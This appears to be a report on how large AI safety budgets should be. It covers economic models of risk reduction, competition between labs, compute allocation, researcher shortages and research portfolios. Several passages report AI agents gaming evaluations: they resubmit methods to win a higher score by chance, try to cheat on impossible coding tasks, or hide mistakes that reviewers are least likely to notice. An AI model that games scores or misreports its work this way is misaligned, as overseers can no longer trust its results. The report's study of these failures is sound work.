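| The damage is twice as large | $2T | $10B | $53B |
| Research can remove only a tenth as much risk | $100B | $10B | $23B |
| Research is ten times as effective per dollar | $1T | $1B | $7B |
| Research is a tenth as effective | $1T | $100B | $230B |
| Research is a hundredth as effective | $1T | $1T | $0 |

Doubling the damage raises the best budget by only 15%. The effectiveness of the research matters far more. When research is very effective, a small budget removes most of the risk. As research becomes less effective, the best budget first grows and then falls to zero, because eventually even the first dollar doesn't pay for itself. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is could therefore recommend budgets that differ thirtyfold.

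The rule is better for judging whether spending should rise than for calculating the total. Safety research inside and outside the companies will cost very roughly $1.5 billion in 2026. On the first row's assumptions, the next dollar would remove $86 of expected loss, and it would remove more than a dollar in all the other rows except the last.

### Jones's estimate for a whole economy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the rule to the United States. In his model, an average American divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years, AI either causes human extinction or does not. The person cares only about their own remaining life, not about future generations.

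The baseline risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. Money can remove at most half of that, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A life is worth $10 million, a conventional figure for US agencies that set safety rules, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing risk, the marginal rule becomes

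*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Solving the full model gives much higher spending, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
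| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

As in the simple example, the best amount to spend is lower when money is either less or more effective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

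The 15.8% fails a simple check against Jones's own inputs, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending that share for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equation uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year of spending to calculate the cost, which appears to cause the discrepancy.

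Charging for all ten years has the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller. On that accounting, the right share is 15.8% for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. At a 1% risk, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged, it is zero. Large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher, or research more effective, than in the baseline. Many experts would accept the higher risk. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

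The assumed shape of the curve could also mislead. In the baseline, the first billion dollars removes only about 0.002% of the removable risk, but a real research field might have a few billion dollars' worth of excellent projects followed by much weaker ones. Funding the excellent projects could then be worthwhile even where the model gives zero spending, and spending trillions could be wasteful even where the model supports it.

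Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove the risk altogether, even if it accepts the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But willingness to pay for a complete fix sets only an upper limit on spending. Deciding how much to spend also requires knowing how much the money would reduce the risk.

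None of these percentages can serve as a company's safety share. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, about six times what the five largest AI developers spent on compute in 2025. Jones doesn't specify what the money would buy, but it would have to pay for much besides alignment research.

### Why competing companies choose less

A company that applies the marginal rule only to its own losses will spend less on safety than is best for society, because most of the damage falls on other people. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, cutting the chance of losing the whole company by one percentage point would be worth about $9.7 billion to its shareholders, compared with $1 trillion to the world in the simple example. With *k* at $10 billion, the shareholders' best safety budget would be zero.

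Competition widens the gap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

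An example with invented numbers shows why the companies' choices differ from those of a planner who controlled all of them. Suppose a company can move $1 billion from speed to safety. Doing so would reduce its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by half a percentage point, an expected loss of $5 billion. It would also reduce the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth $10 billion to the world but only $100 million to a company with $1 trillion to lose. The company therefore keeps spending the money on speed. The planner would move it to safety, because a rival gains the chance of winning that the company gives up, so society loses nothing from that change.

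Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates the shared danger from the contest for the prize in the same way, and adds a third part for how heavily companies discount the future.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a company can expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence only if the number of companies is below a critical level. When there are more, companies keep racing even though they expect success to have negative value. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If that describes the AI industry, a low safety share is poor evidence that a company's leaders think the risk is low.

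Companies with few competitors may use extra resources to improve safety as well as capability, according to UChicago Harris. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources reduce risk when the number of companies is below the same critical number and increase it when the number is above, though they bring the technology sooner in either case. Cheaper compute could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many companies are in it.

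A company could also gain by committing to move slowly and invest in safety. If rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down too, which may leave all the companies better off. This gives a company a selfish reason to make a pledge that outsiders can check, since rivals have no reason to respond otherwise.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that profit-seeking companies can sometimes hold back without government intervention. In its model, two companies continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety advances at a fixed rate, and danger begins once AI capability gets ahead of safety. Both companies pause when they are level with each other and only slightly ahead of safety, but both race when they are far ahead of it, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*,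 Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. Because the model fixes the rate of safety progress, it addresses how fast companies should go but can't show how much they should spend on safety.

### One company's compute

Gan comes closest to calculating a share of compute. In the model, a regulator divides one company's compute to minimise the probability of catastrophe, subject to a cap on how much service customers lose and a maximum delay of 12 months for any new capability. The delay limit represents the risk that rivals overtake the company.

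As before, the company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Its capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts. Capability grows at the rate

φ(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^ε,

where *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The function φ(*F*) is research productivity, which rises tenfold along the way because stronger models do research faster. The exponent ε determines how much compute affects the pace, and Gan sets it at one half. Halving the research share therefore reduces the pace to 71% of what it was. Since total compute doubles every six months, the slower company soon makes up part of the difference: it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18.

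Risk comes in two forms. *State risk* builds up each month the company operates a model at a given capability level, because something could go wrong at any time. *Step risk* comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing down adds months of state risk but doesn't change step risk.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from then on. At the starting share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. At full speed the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a judgement Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

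### Whether customers or capability research should pay

In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share of compute rises to 14.8% and customers' share falls to 35.2%. Gan then asks which source should provide the next percentage point for safety.

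Taking the safety share from capability research reduces risk more, because safety researchers have more time before each later model arrives. But it also delays the end of capability research, when its chips become available for other work. Customers lose a lot from this delay if they can use those chips immediately, but much less if the chips are unsuitable for serving them.

In the table, *hazard* is the total danger that builds up over the period. A hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe.

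| One more point of safety compute | From customers | From research, if customers can use the freed chips | From research, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Service lost (index units) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Reduction per unit of service lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute for safety if customers would get 63.5% of compute once capability research ends. Customers are the better source if they would get more than that, and capability research should contribute too if they would get less. In Gan's two main cases customers would get 95% or 45%, so the choice depends on whether they can use the freed chips.

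The 63.5% threshold is the share customers would receive after the period. It differs from the similar 64% figure discussed with Anthropic's accounts, which is capability research's share at the start.

Several assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Change to the baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on the freed chips |
| Period lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Depends on the freed chips |
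| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research pace responds in full (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
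| Extra service loses value faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Extra service loses value more slowly | 42.9% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |

A threshold above 100% means that capability research is cheaper whatever customers can use, since they can't get more than all the compute.

Gan cites short-run estimates of how demand for language models responds to price, which imply that extra service loses value much faster than the baseline assumes. That would push the threshold far above 100% and favour taking compute from capability research. Customers may respond more strongly to price over a longer period, which would bring the threshold back down.

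Competition makes a company likely to take extra safety compute from customers rather than from research. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company sells less compute than customers would buy, so it must value research compute above the revenue it gives up. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits the company but not society. A regulator who counted the risk of catastrophe would take extra safety compute from research before rationing customers further.

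However, the choice of source makes little difference to risk at this budget. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.91 percentage points in the most flexible plans. Deciding when to spend the safety compute matters several times as much.

### Spending early

If safety gets a constant 14.8% of compute, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The regulator can reduce it further, while leaving customers no worse off, by giving safety more compute at the start and less later. The best twelve-stage plan starts safety at more than a third of all compute, cuts it to the 5% minimum by the midpoint in capability, and lowers the probability to 51%. A simpler plan, which gives safety 25.8% until capability reaches 0.3 and 5% afterwards, lowers it to 52%.

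Safety knowledge gained earlier helps against more of the dangers that follow, and by the last month almost none remain. Giving a percentage point of compute to safety research also takes less service away from customers early on, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

Gan also reports that the same approach reduces a 25% probability to 14%. This isn't an independent test, because Gan gets the lower-risk case by scaling down all the hazards by the same factor. The best plan therefore removes about 49% of the total hazard in both cases.

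The advantage of starting early depends on early research staying useful. In the baseline, knowledge from studying weak models protects just as well against strong ones. But a technique for detecting deception in one generation of models might fail on the next, and some experiments may be impossible until stronger models exist. Waiting could be better if safety research became more productive as models improved, but its productivity would have to more than triple over the period. A smaller rise could be enough if early knowledge also lost its value.

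The baseline also assumes that learning depends on safety's *share* of compute, so 5% produces as much learning after the company's compute doubles as it did before. If learning depends on the absolute amount, the same 5% produces more later, as the company's compute grows. That removes one reason to start early, though the need to protect against future danger remains.

### From a lower risk to a target

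In Gan's calculation, the regulator chooses in advance how much service customers can lose, so the calculation doesn't determine how large the safety share should be. Choosing a loss of 11.5% leads to the 14.8% figure. The table shows the results of other choices, assuming that safety's share stays constant and all the extra compute comes from customers.

| Service customers give up | Safety share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
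|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 15% | 35% | 58% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 19% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 4% | 31% |

The marginal rule can help choose a row. Each 1% of service that customers give up lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points between the first two rows, and by 0.28 points between the last two. One percent of service is about five and a half days' worth. If the catastrophe killed everyone and each life was worth $10 million, a 0.28-point reduction would be worth $28,000 per person. If the probability started at 5% instead of 75%, the reduction from giving up the same 1% of service would be worth about $1,600 per person. Few people would pay that much for five and a half days of AI services, so even the last row satisfies the rule.

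The calculation supports giving safety well above 5% of compute more strongly than it supports the literal result of 46%. In Gan's model, total compute keeps doubling whatever happens to sales, but a company that served almost no customers would struggle to pay for its chips.

Even that weaker conclusion depends on safety research being productive. Gan bases the productivity of safety research on a judgement from the AI Futures Project that a regime requiring proof of safety would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. If research is only a quarter as productive, full speed leads to catastrophe 97.9% of the time, and raising safety's share of compute to 14.5% lowers that to 96.8%, a drop of about one percentage point instead of 17.

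The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because AI systems still under human control can help align their successors. If the danger instead stays at the level it had reached by then until new knowledge reduces it, the same 14.5% share lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%. If it continues at a quarter of that level, the reduction is larger, from 96% to 85%.

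The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports checking all the output. A mistake there could change the results, but the inputs are a bigger source of doubt, because most are assumptions or other people's judgements. The model also assumes that only one company is regulated and that its rivals never respond. The 12-month deadline is generous given that leading American companies are only a few months apart. This hardly matters at the small budget, where the best plans delay new capabilities by at most a little over a month. But at the largest budget, some of the best plans delay them by more than five months, which could be enough for a rival to take the lead.

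Better records of compute use could replace some of these assumptions. The hardest quantity to measure is how much a particular piece of safety research reduces the danger, which Gan distinguishes from the number of publications or completed evaluations.

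## What limits the research that extra money and compute can buy

A research team needs people, supervision, compute and suitable models at the same time, so more of one achieves little when another has run out. If a team's chips sit idle because nobody has time to design experiments, a larger cluster won't help. Calculations of the best safety budget leave out these shortages when they assume that extra money or compute turns into research at a predictable rate.

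### Applicants and places

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has plenty of applicants. It received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,296 for the previous cohort, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The next table uses figures from its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which leaves out duplicate applications.

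| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' own review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or research group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

SPAR, another mentoring programme, accepted about 18% of applicants in a recent round, according to one applicant's account, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025).

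We can't tell from these rates how many good researchers the programmes turned away, partly because the same people apply to several. MATS's waiting list is better evidence, since it included 63 people whom mentors had ranked. MATS offered each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, so taking all 63 would have cost $1.7 million plus housing and office space. Funders are committing hundreds of millions of dollars to the field, so money probably wasn't the main obstacle. If the mentors had no time for more fellows, a larger grant to MATS would not have helped.

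MATS may also reject people who would have done well. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, and found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. Rejected applicants have no ratings, so nobody knows how they would have performed. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, while the number of applicants ranged from 878 to 1,454. Attracting more applicants did not visibly produce better fellows, though mentors may judge each cohort by the standard of the last.

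Higher salaries can draw experienced people from other jobs, but they also raise the cost of employing those already in the field. If a funder increases its budget by 50% and salaries rise by 20%, it can employ only 25% more people.

### Experienced supervisors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. AI automation is making the shortage worse, because it raises the standard that human researchers have to meet. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the field's hiring needs, also describes a good supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them.

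Supervisors take years to train, so their number can't grow as fast as a grant budget. Grant commitments to outside technical research are on course to triple in one year. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, each training three people at a time, and a third of the trainees become supervisors after three years. The number of supervisors then doubles every three years, or grows by 26% a year. If AI companies hire half of the new supervisors, and those supervisors train no one outside the companies, growth in the number of outside supervisors falls to about 14% a year.

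Companies hire many of the people these programmes train. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds outsiders to do safety research for four months. According to one Anthropic job listing, over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer; a later listing gives 25% to 50%. Fellows who join Anthropic may do more valuable work there, where they have better access to models, but a foundation can't count on them to supervise its next group of grantees.

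The supply of mentors may be more flexible than the interviews suggest. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 57 mentors for 98 fellows, and its *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so the number of mentors grew 75% in a year. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as took part. However, mentoring one fellow for a summer alongside another job is much easier than running a research team for several years.

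Funders are also short of experienced staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. A shortage of grant investigators at Coefficient Giving can delay other donors' money as well as its own.

### Compute for outside researchers

Compute is becoming a larger part of the cost of a new researcher. The table compares the MATS summer offer with the winter 2027 offer for MATS fellows and the terms in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

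| Programme | Stipend | Compute | Compute per dollar of stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $0.80 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $19,200 | $24,000 | $1.25 |
| Anthropic Fellows | About $16,700 a month | About $15,000 a month | $0.90 |

A funder that pays a researcher's salary but provides no compute may be covering only about half the cost of the work. A foundation can still afford these budgets, and it can buy this kind of compute quickly.

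In October 2026, Nvidia pledged British researchers a much larger amount, compute worth $50 million a year for five years, to support research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for the wider research community, and the rest goes to Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). British cloud companies that work with Nvidia will provide access to the compute. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that Britain has no major AI developers and hopes to lead in evaluating AI systems and managing their risks.

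At $2.25 per chip-hour, Nvidia's annual pledge of $50 million would keep about 2,500 H100s running all year. That is a little under half the number of chips in Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer with 5,500 of Nvidia's GH200s. It is also about 0.15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The pledge would buy fewer chip-hours if Nvidia values them at a higher price, and more each year if prices fall. The British government plans to spend about £1 billion on AI research computing by 2030 (Tomás, 2025, *UK boosts AI ambitions with $1.3B investment*). Spread over five years, that would be roughly five times Nvidia's annual pledge, but it covers every kind of AI research.

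The pledge is large for the number of people who might use it. At the Anthropic Fellows' rate of $15,000 a month, $50 million would supply a year of compute to about 280 full-time researchers, more than half the estimated 500 people worldwide who did technical safety work outside the AI companies in 2025. The pledge doesn't cover salaries, so unless British universities and funders hire many more safety researchers, the field can use all the compute only by running much larger experiments or giving some of the work to AI agents.

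### Access to frontier models

Donors can fund a good deal of outside research that doesn't require special access to the companies' models. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and paid public APIs, yet over 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers.

Research on unreleased models needs the developer's permission, but companies can offer some access through joint projects. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, pairs outside researchers with OpenAI mentors. One of the six recommendations from the MATS interviews is to give people access to production codebases, the software companies actually use. A foundation can make this access a condition of joint funding, but the company still has to agree.

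### AI systems as researchers

AI agents could ease the shortage of people, because a company or funder can run more of them simply by paying for more compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour. Their agents tried to make models less prone to:

- flattering users by agreeing with false beliefs
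- answering harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- obeying instructions hidden in data they process
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- treating people differently because of their demographic group
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on several safety benchmarks, and the agent used the score to choose what to try next. On each benchmark, the score was

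fraction closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. Closing 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another gives √(0.64 × 0.16) = 32%, while the ordinary average would be 40%. If a method made no progress on one benchmark, its overall score was zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

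The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating.

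For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to get ahead, or 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea passed the ability checks and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents could learn from every result. Their score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also point out that researchers at frontier companies might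 have produced stronger ideas.

The researchers paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips used for training, while one person's eight hours cost up to $1,200. In a separate test, 30 runs that began with a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems like these, senior researchers' time may be better spent designing tests than suggesting methods.

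Another experiment depended on access that outsiders don't have. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result shows how useful compute can be once a researcher has both the right model and a score to improve. It doesn't show that agents could replace the company's alignment training, because the audit covers only those failures and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training.

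### Open-ended questions

Agents did much worse on questions without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the AI models, and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

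The agents searched the literature, repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When other AI reviewers found serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A second system, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems on one of the questions.

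Both agents also left most of their budget for running AI models unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. One spent just over a third and the other about 40%. Giving them $6,000 would probably not have helped, because they didn't identify which parts of the problem needed more work.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so this limit may not last. Still, the results are a reason for caution about replacing scarce senior researchers with a large computing budget.

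### Why a clear score makes compute useful

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, from *fuzzy* tasks, which lack clear criteria. An example of a fuzzy task is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one, which people may get systematically wrong.

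Suppose one in 100 research ideas works and agents try 200. If a test passes both good ideas but also 5% of the bad ones, about ten bad ideas get through, and only one in six of the ideas that pass works. Trying 2,000 ideas produces ten times as many real successes and ten times as many false ones, so the proportion doesn't improve. Experienced supervisors still have to tell them apart. A senior researcher who spent half an hour on each of the 1,601 attempts in the Chen experiment would need 20 working weeks to read them all.

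Agents' false successes may be especially hard to spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to win human approval leaves behind the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Mistakes can also be correlated. Three checks that each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time will all miss it 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they share the same blind spot. A funder that pays for more checks without examining what they have in common may become more confident even though the extra checks add little safety.

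Human alignment research has these problems too, and the paper doesn't test its argument about future systems experimentally. AI reviewers could also make some fuzzy work easier to score. In the Kirgis study, the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the study couldn't show whether the AI reviewers were recognising quality or would have rejected any paper. It would be useful for a funder to support testing them on a mixture of good and bad research, because reliable reviewers would allow much more compute to go into open-ended questions.

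### When safety research speeds up capability

Research that can easily use more compute may also help companies build more capable systems. Research on defences against hidden instructions, the third failure on the list above, is an example. An agent that obeys a command buried in an email is dangerous, and customers are reluctant to let it read their inboxes. A good defence makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. The company can then spend the extra revenue on chips and train a more powerful model sooner.

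Automated research could advance capabilities more directly. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks in the Chen experiment with tests of coding or mathematics, much the same system could search for ways to make models more capable. Capability research usually has clearer scores, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, so better research agents might speed it up more than they speed up alignment.

The usual reply is that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems anyway, so outside research would speed up capabilities only slightly while giving people safer systems sooner. This also weakens the case for the grant, because if a company would have built the same defence six months later, the grant provides only six months of extra protection. The grant is worth much more if the company would have stopped at a defence good enough for customers, and the outside researchers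 develop one that also withstands rare and dangerous attacks.

A funder can compare a project's direct safety benefit with the harm from speeding up AI by expressing both as changes in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an extra month of preparation lowers that probability by 0.3 percentage points, so losing a day raises it by about 0.01 points. A project that directly lowers the probability by 0.02 points and brings powerful AI forward by one day still reduces it by about 0.01 points overall. If the project brings powerful AI forward by three days, it does more harm than good. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the comparison shows why a small speedup is no reason to reject a valuable project, and why calling a project "safety research" isn't enough to justify funding it.

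Researchers can measure part of the spillover cheaply. The Chen experiment used ability checks to reject methods that made a model worse, but it had no rule against methods that made a model better. A funder could ask grantees to report gains as well as losses on such tests, though this wouldn't measure the effect of higher revenue. When a project would mainly improve a product, the funder can leave the company to pay for it. The funder's money is likely to add more when spent on things companies have less reason to provide, such as independent benchmarks, senior supervisors outside the companies, and work on how to judge research that has no clear score.

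## The mathematics of backing many approaches or few

A funder with enough researchers, supervisors and compute still has to choose which approaches they should work on. Suppose that one approach has a 20% chance of solving the alignment problem if it gets the whole budget, and that ten others would each have a 5% chance if the budget were split equally among them. (These probabilities are invented, since nobody can measure the real ones.) Although each of the ten is much less likely to succeed than the first, the funder needs only one of them to work.

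An approach that works with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the approaches are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their chances of failing, so

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If ten independent approaches each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, twice the chance of the single strong approach. Five would have a 23% chance, still slightly better than the strong one. Each addition helps less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. The first approach adds 5 percentage points, the tenth adds 3.2, and a twentieth would add 1.9.

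### Shared assumptions

The ten approaches may share an assumption, such as that weak models can check stronger ones, and all fail together if it is false. If the assumption holds with probability *a* and each approach still has a 5% chance overall, each must work with probability *p* ÷ *a* when it holds, and the formula becomes

chance that at least one works = *a* × [1 − (1 − *p*/*a*)ⁿ].

| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Each approach's chance if it holds | Chance that at least one of ten works |
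|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, the ten approaches together are only half as likely to succeed as the strong one. Adding more that rely on the same assumption wouldn't help, because even a thousand could not raise the total chance of success above 10%. If five approaches relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently had a 10% chance of holding, the total would be 18%. If each of the ten relied on a different assumption, it would be back at 40%. A funder in this position should spend more time working out what its projects have in common before looking for more.

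The same calculation applies to mistakes in the funder's own estimates. If the funder used the same optimistic reasoning for all ten approaches, each may really have a 10% chance, or none may have any chance. If those two possibilities are equally likely, the chance that at least one approach works is again 33%.

Occasionally the correlation is negative. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that a problem in basic research sometimes has only one right solution, and nobody knows in advance which it is. If at most one of the ten approaches can work, their chances add up to 50%.

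### Splitting a budget too thinly

Dividing the budget among ten approaches could lower each one's chance of success below 5%, because a tenth of the budget might be too little to hire a full team or run a useful experiment. If each chance falls to 1%, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%, and the funder should back the strong approach instead. The ten together do better than the strong approach only if each keeps at least a 2.2% chance.

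The funder can also back between one and ten approaches. Suppose the budget is $50 million, and each weaker approach has a 5% chance of success with $10 million but only a 1% chance with $5 million. Fully funding five of them gives a 23% chance that at least one succeeds, which is slightly better than the strong approach and much better than underfunding all ten.

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied the same problem with researchers in place of money. In his example, chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule can choose between two methods, and he assumes for simplicity that the two will not both succeed. A *return function* gives the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it. One of his return functions rises quickly at first and then levels off:

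*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*)).

Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* determines how quickly extra staff help. If there are *N* chemists in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*.

If ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is at least *kN*, everyone should work on the better method. The table shows an example in which one method has a potential of 40%, the other 10%, and *k* is 0.02.

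| Researchers | Best division | Chance of success | Chance if everyone uses the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 and 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 85 and 15 | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| 400 | 235 and 165 | 49% | 40% |

A field of 100 researchers should concentrate on one method, since diversifying improves its odds of success by less than one percentage point. With 400 researchers, diversifying improves the odds by nine points. A weak approach can therefore become worth funding as a field grows, even if nobody has become more optimistic about it.

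Kitcher's other return function rises slowly until a method has a critical mass of researchers. If a method needs 100 people to reach its full potential, 50 people achieve half of that, but ten achieve only about 3%. A community choosing between two methods should pursue both if it has enough people to staff both fully. If it has only enough people for one, or fewer, everyone should work on the better method. For sizes in between, the answer depends on how much better that method is.

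### Which project to try first

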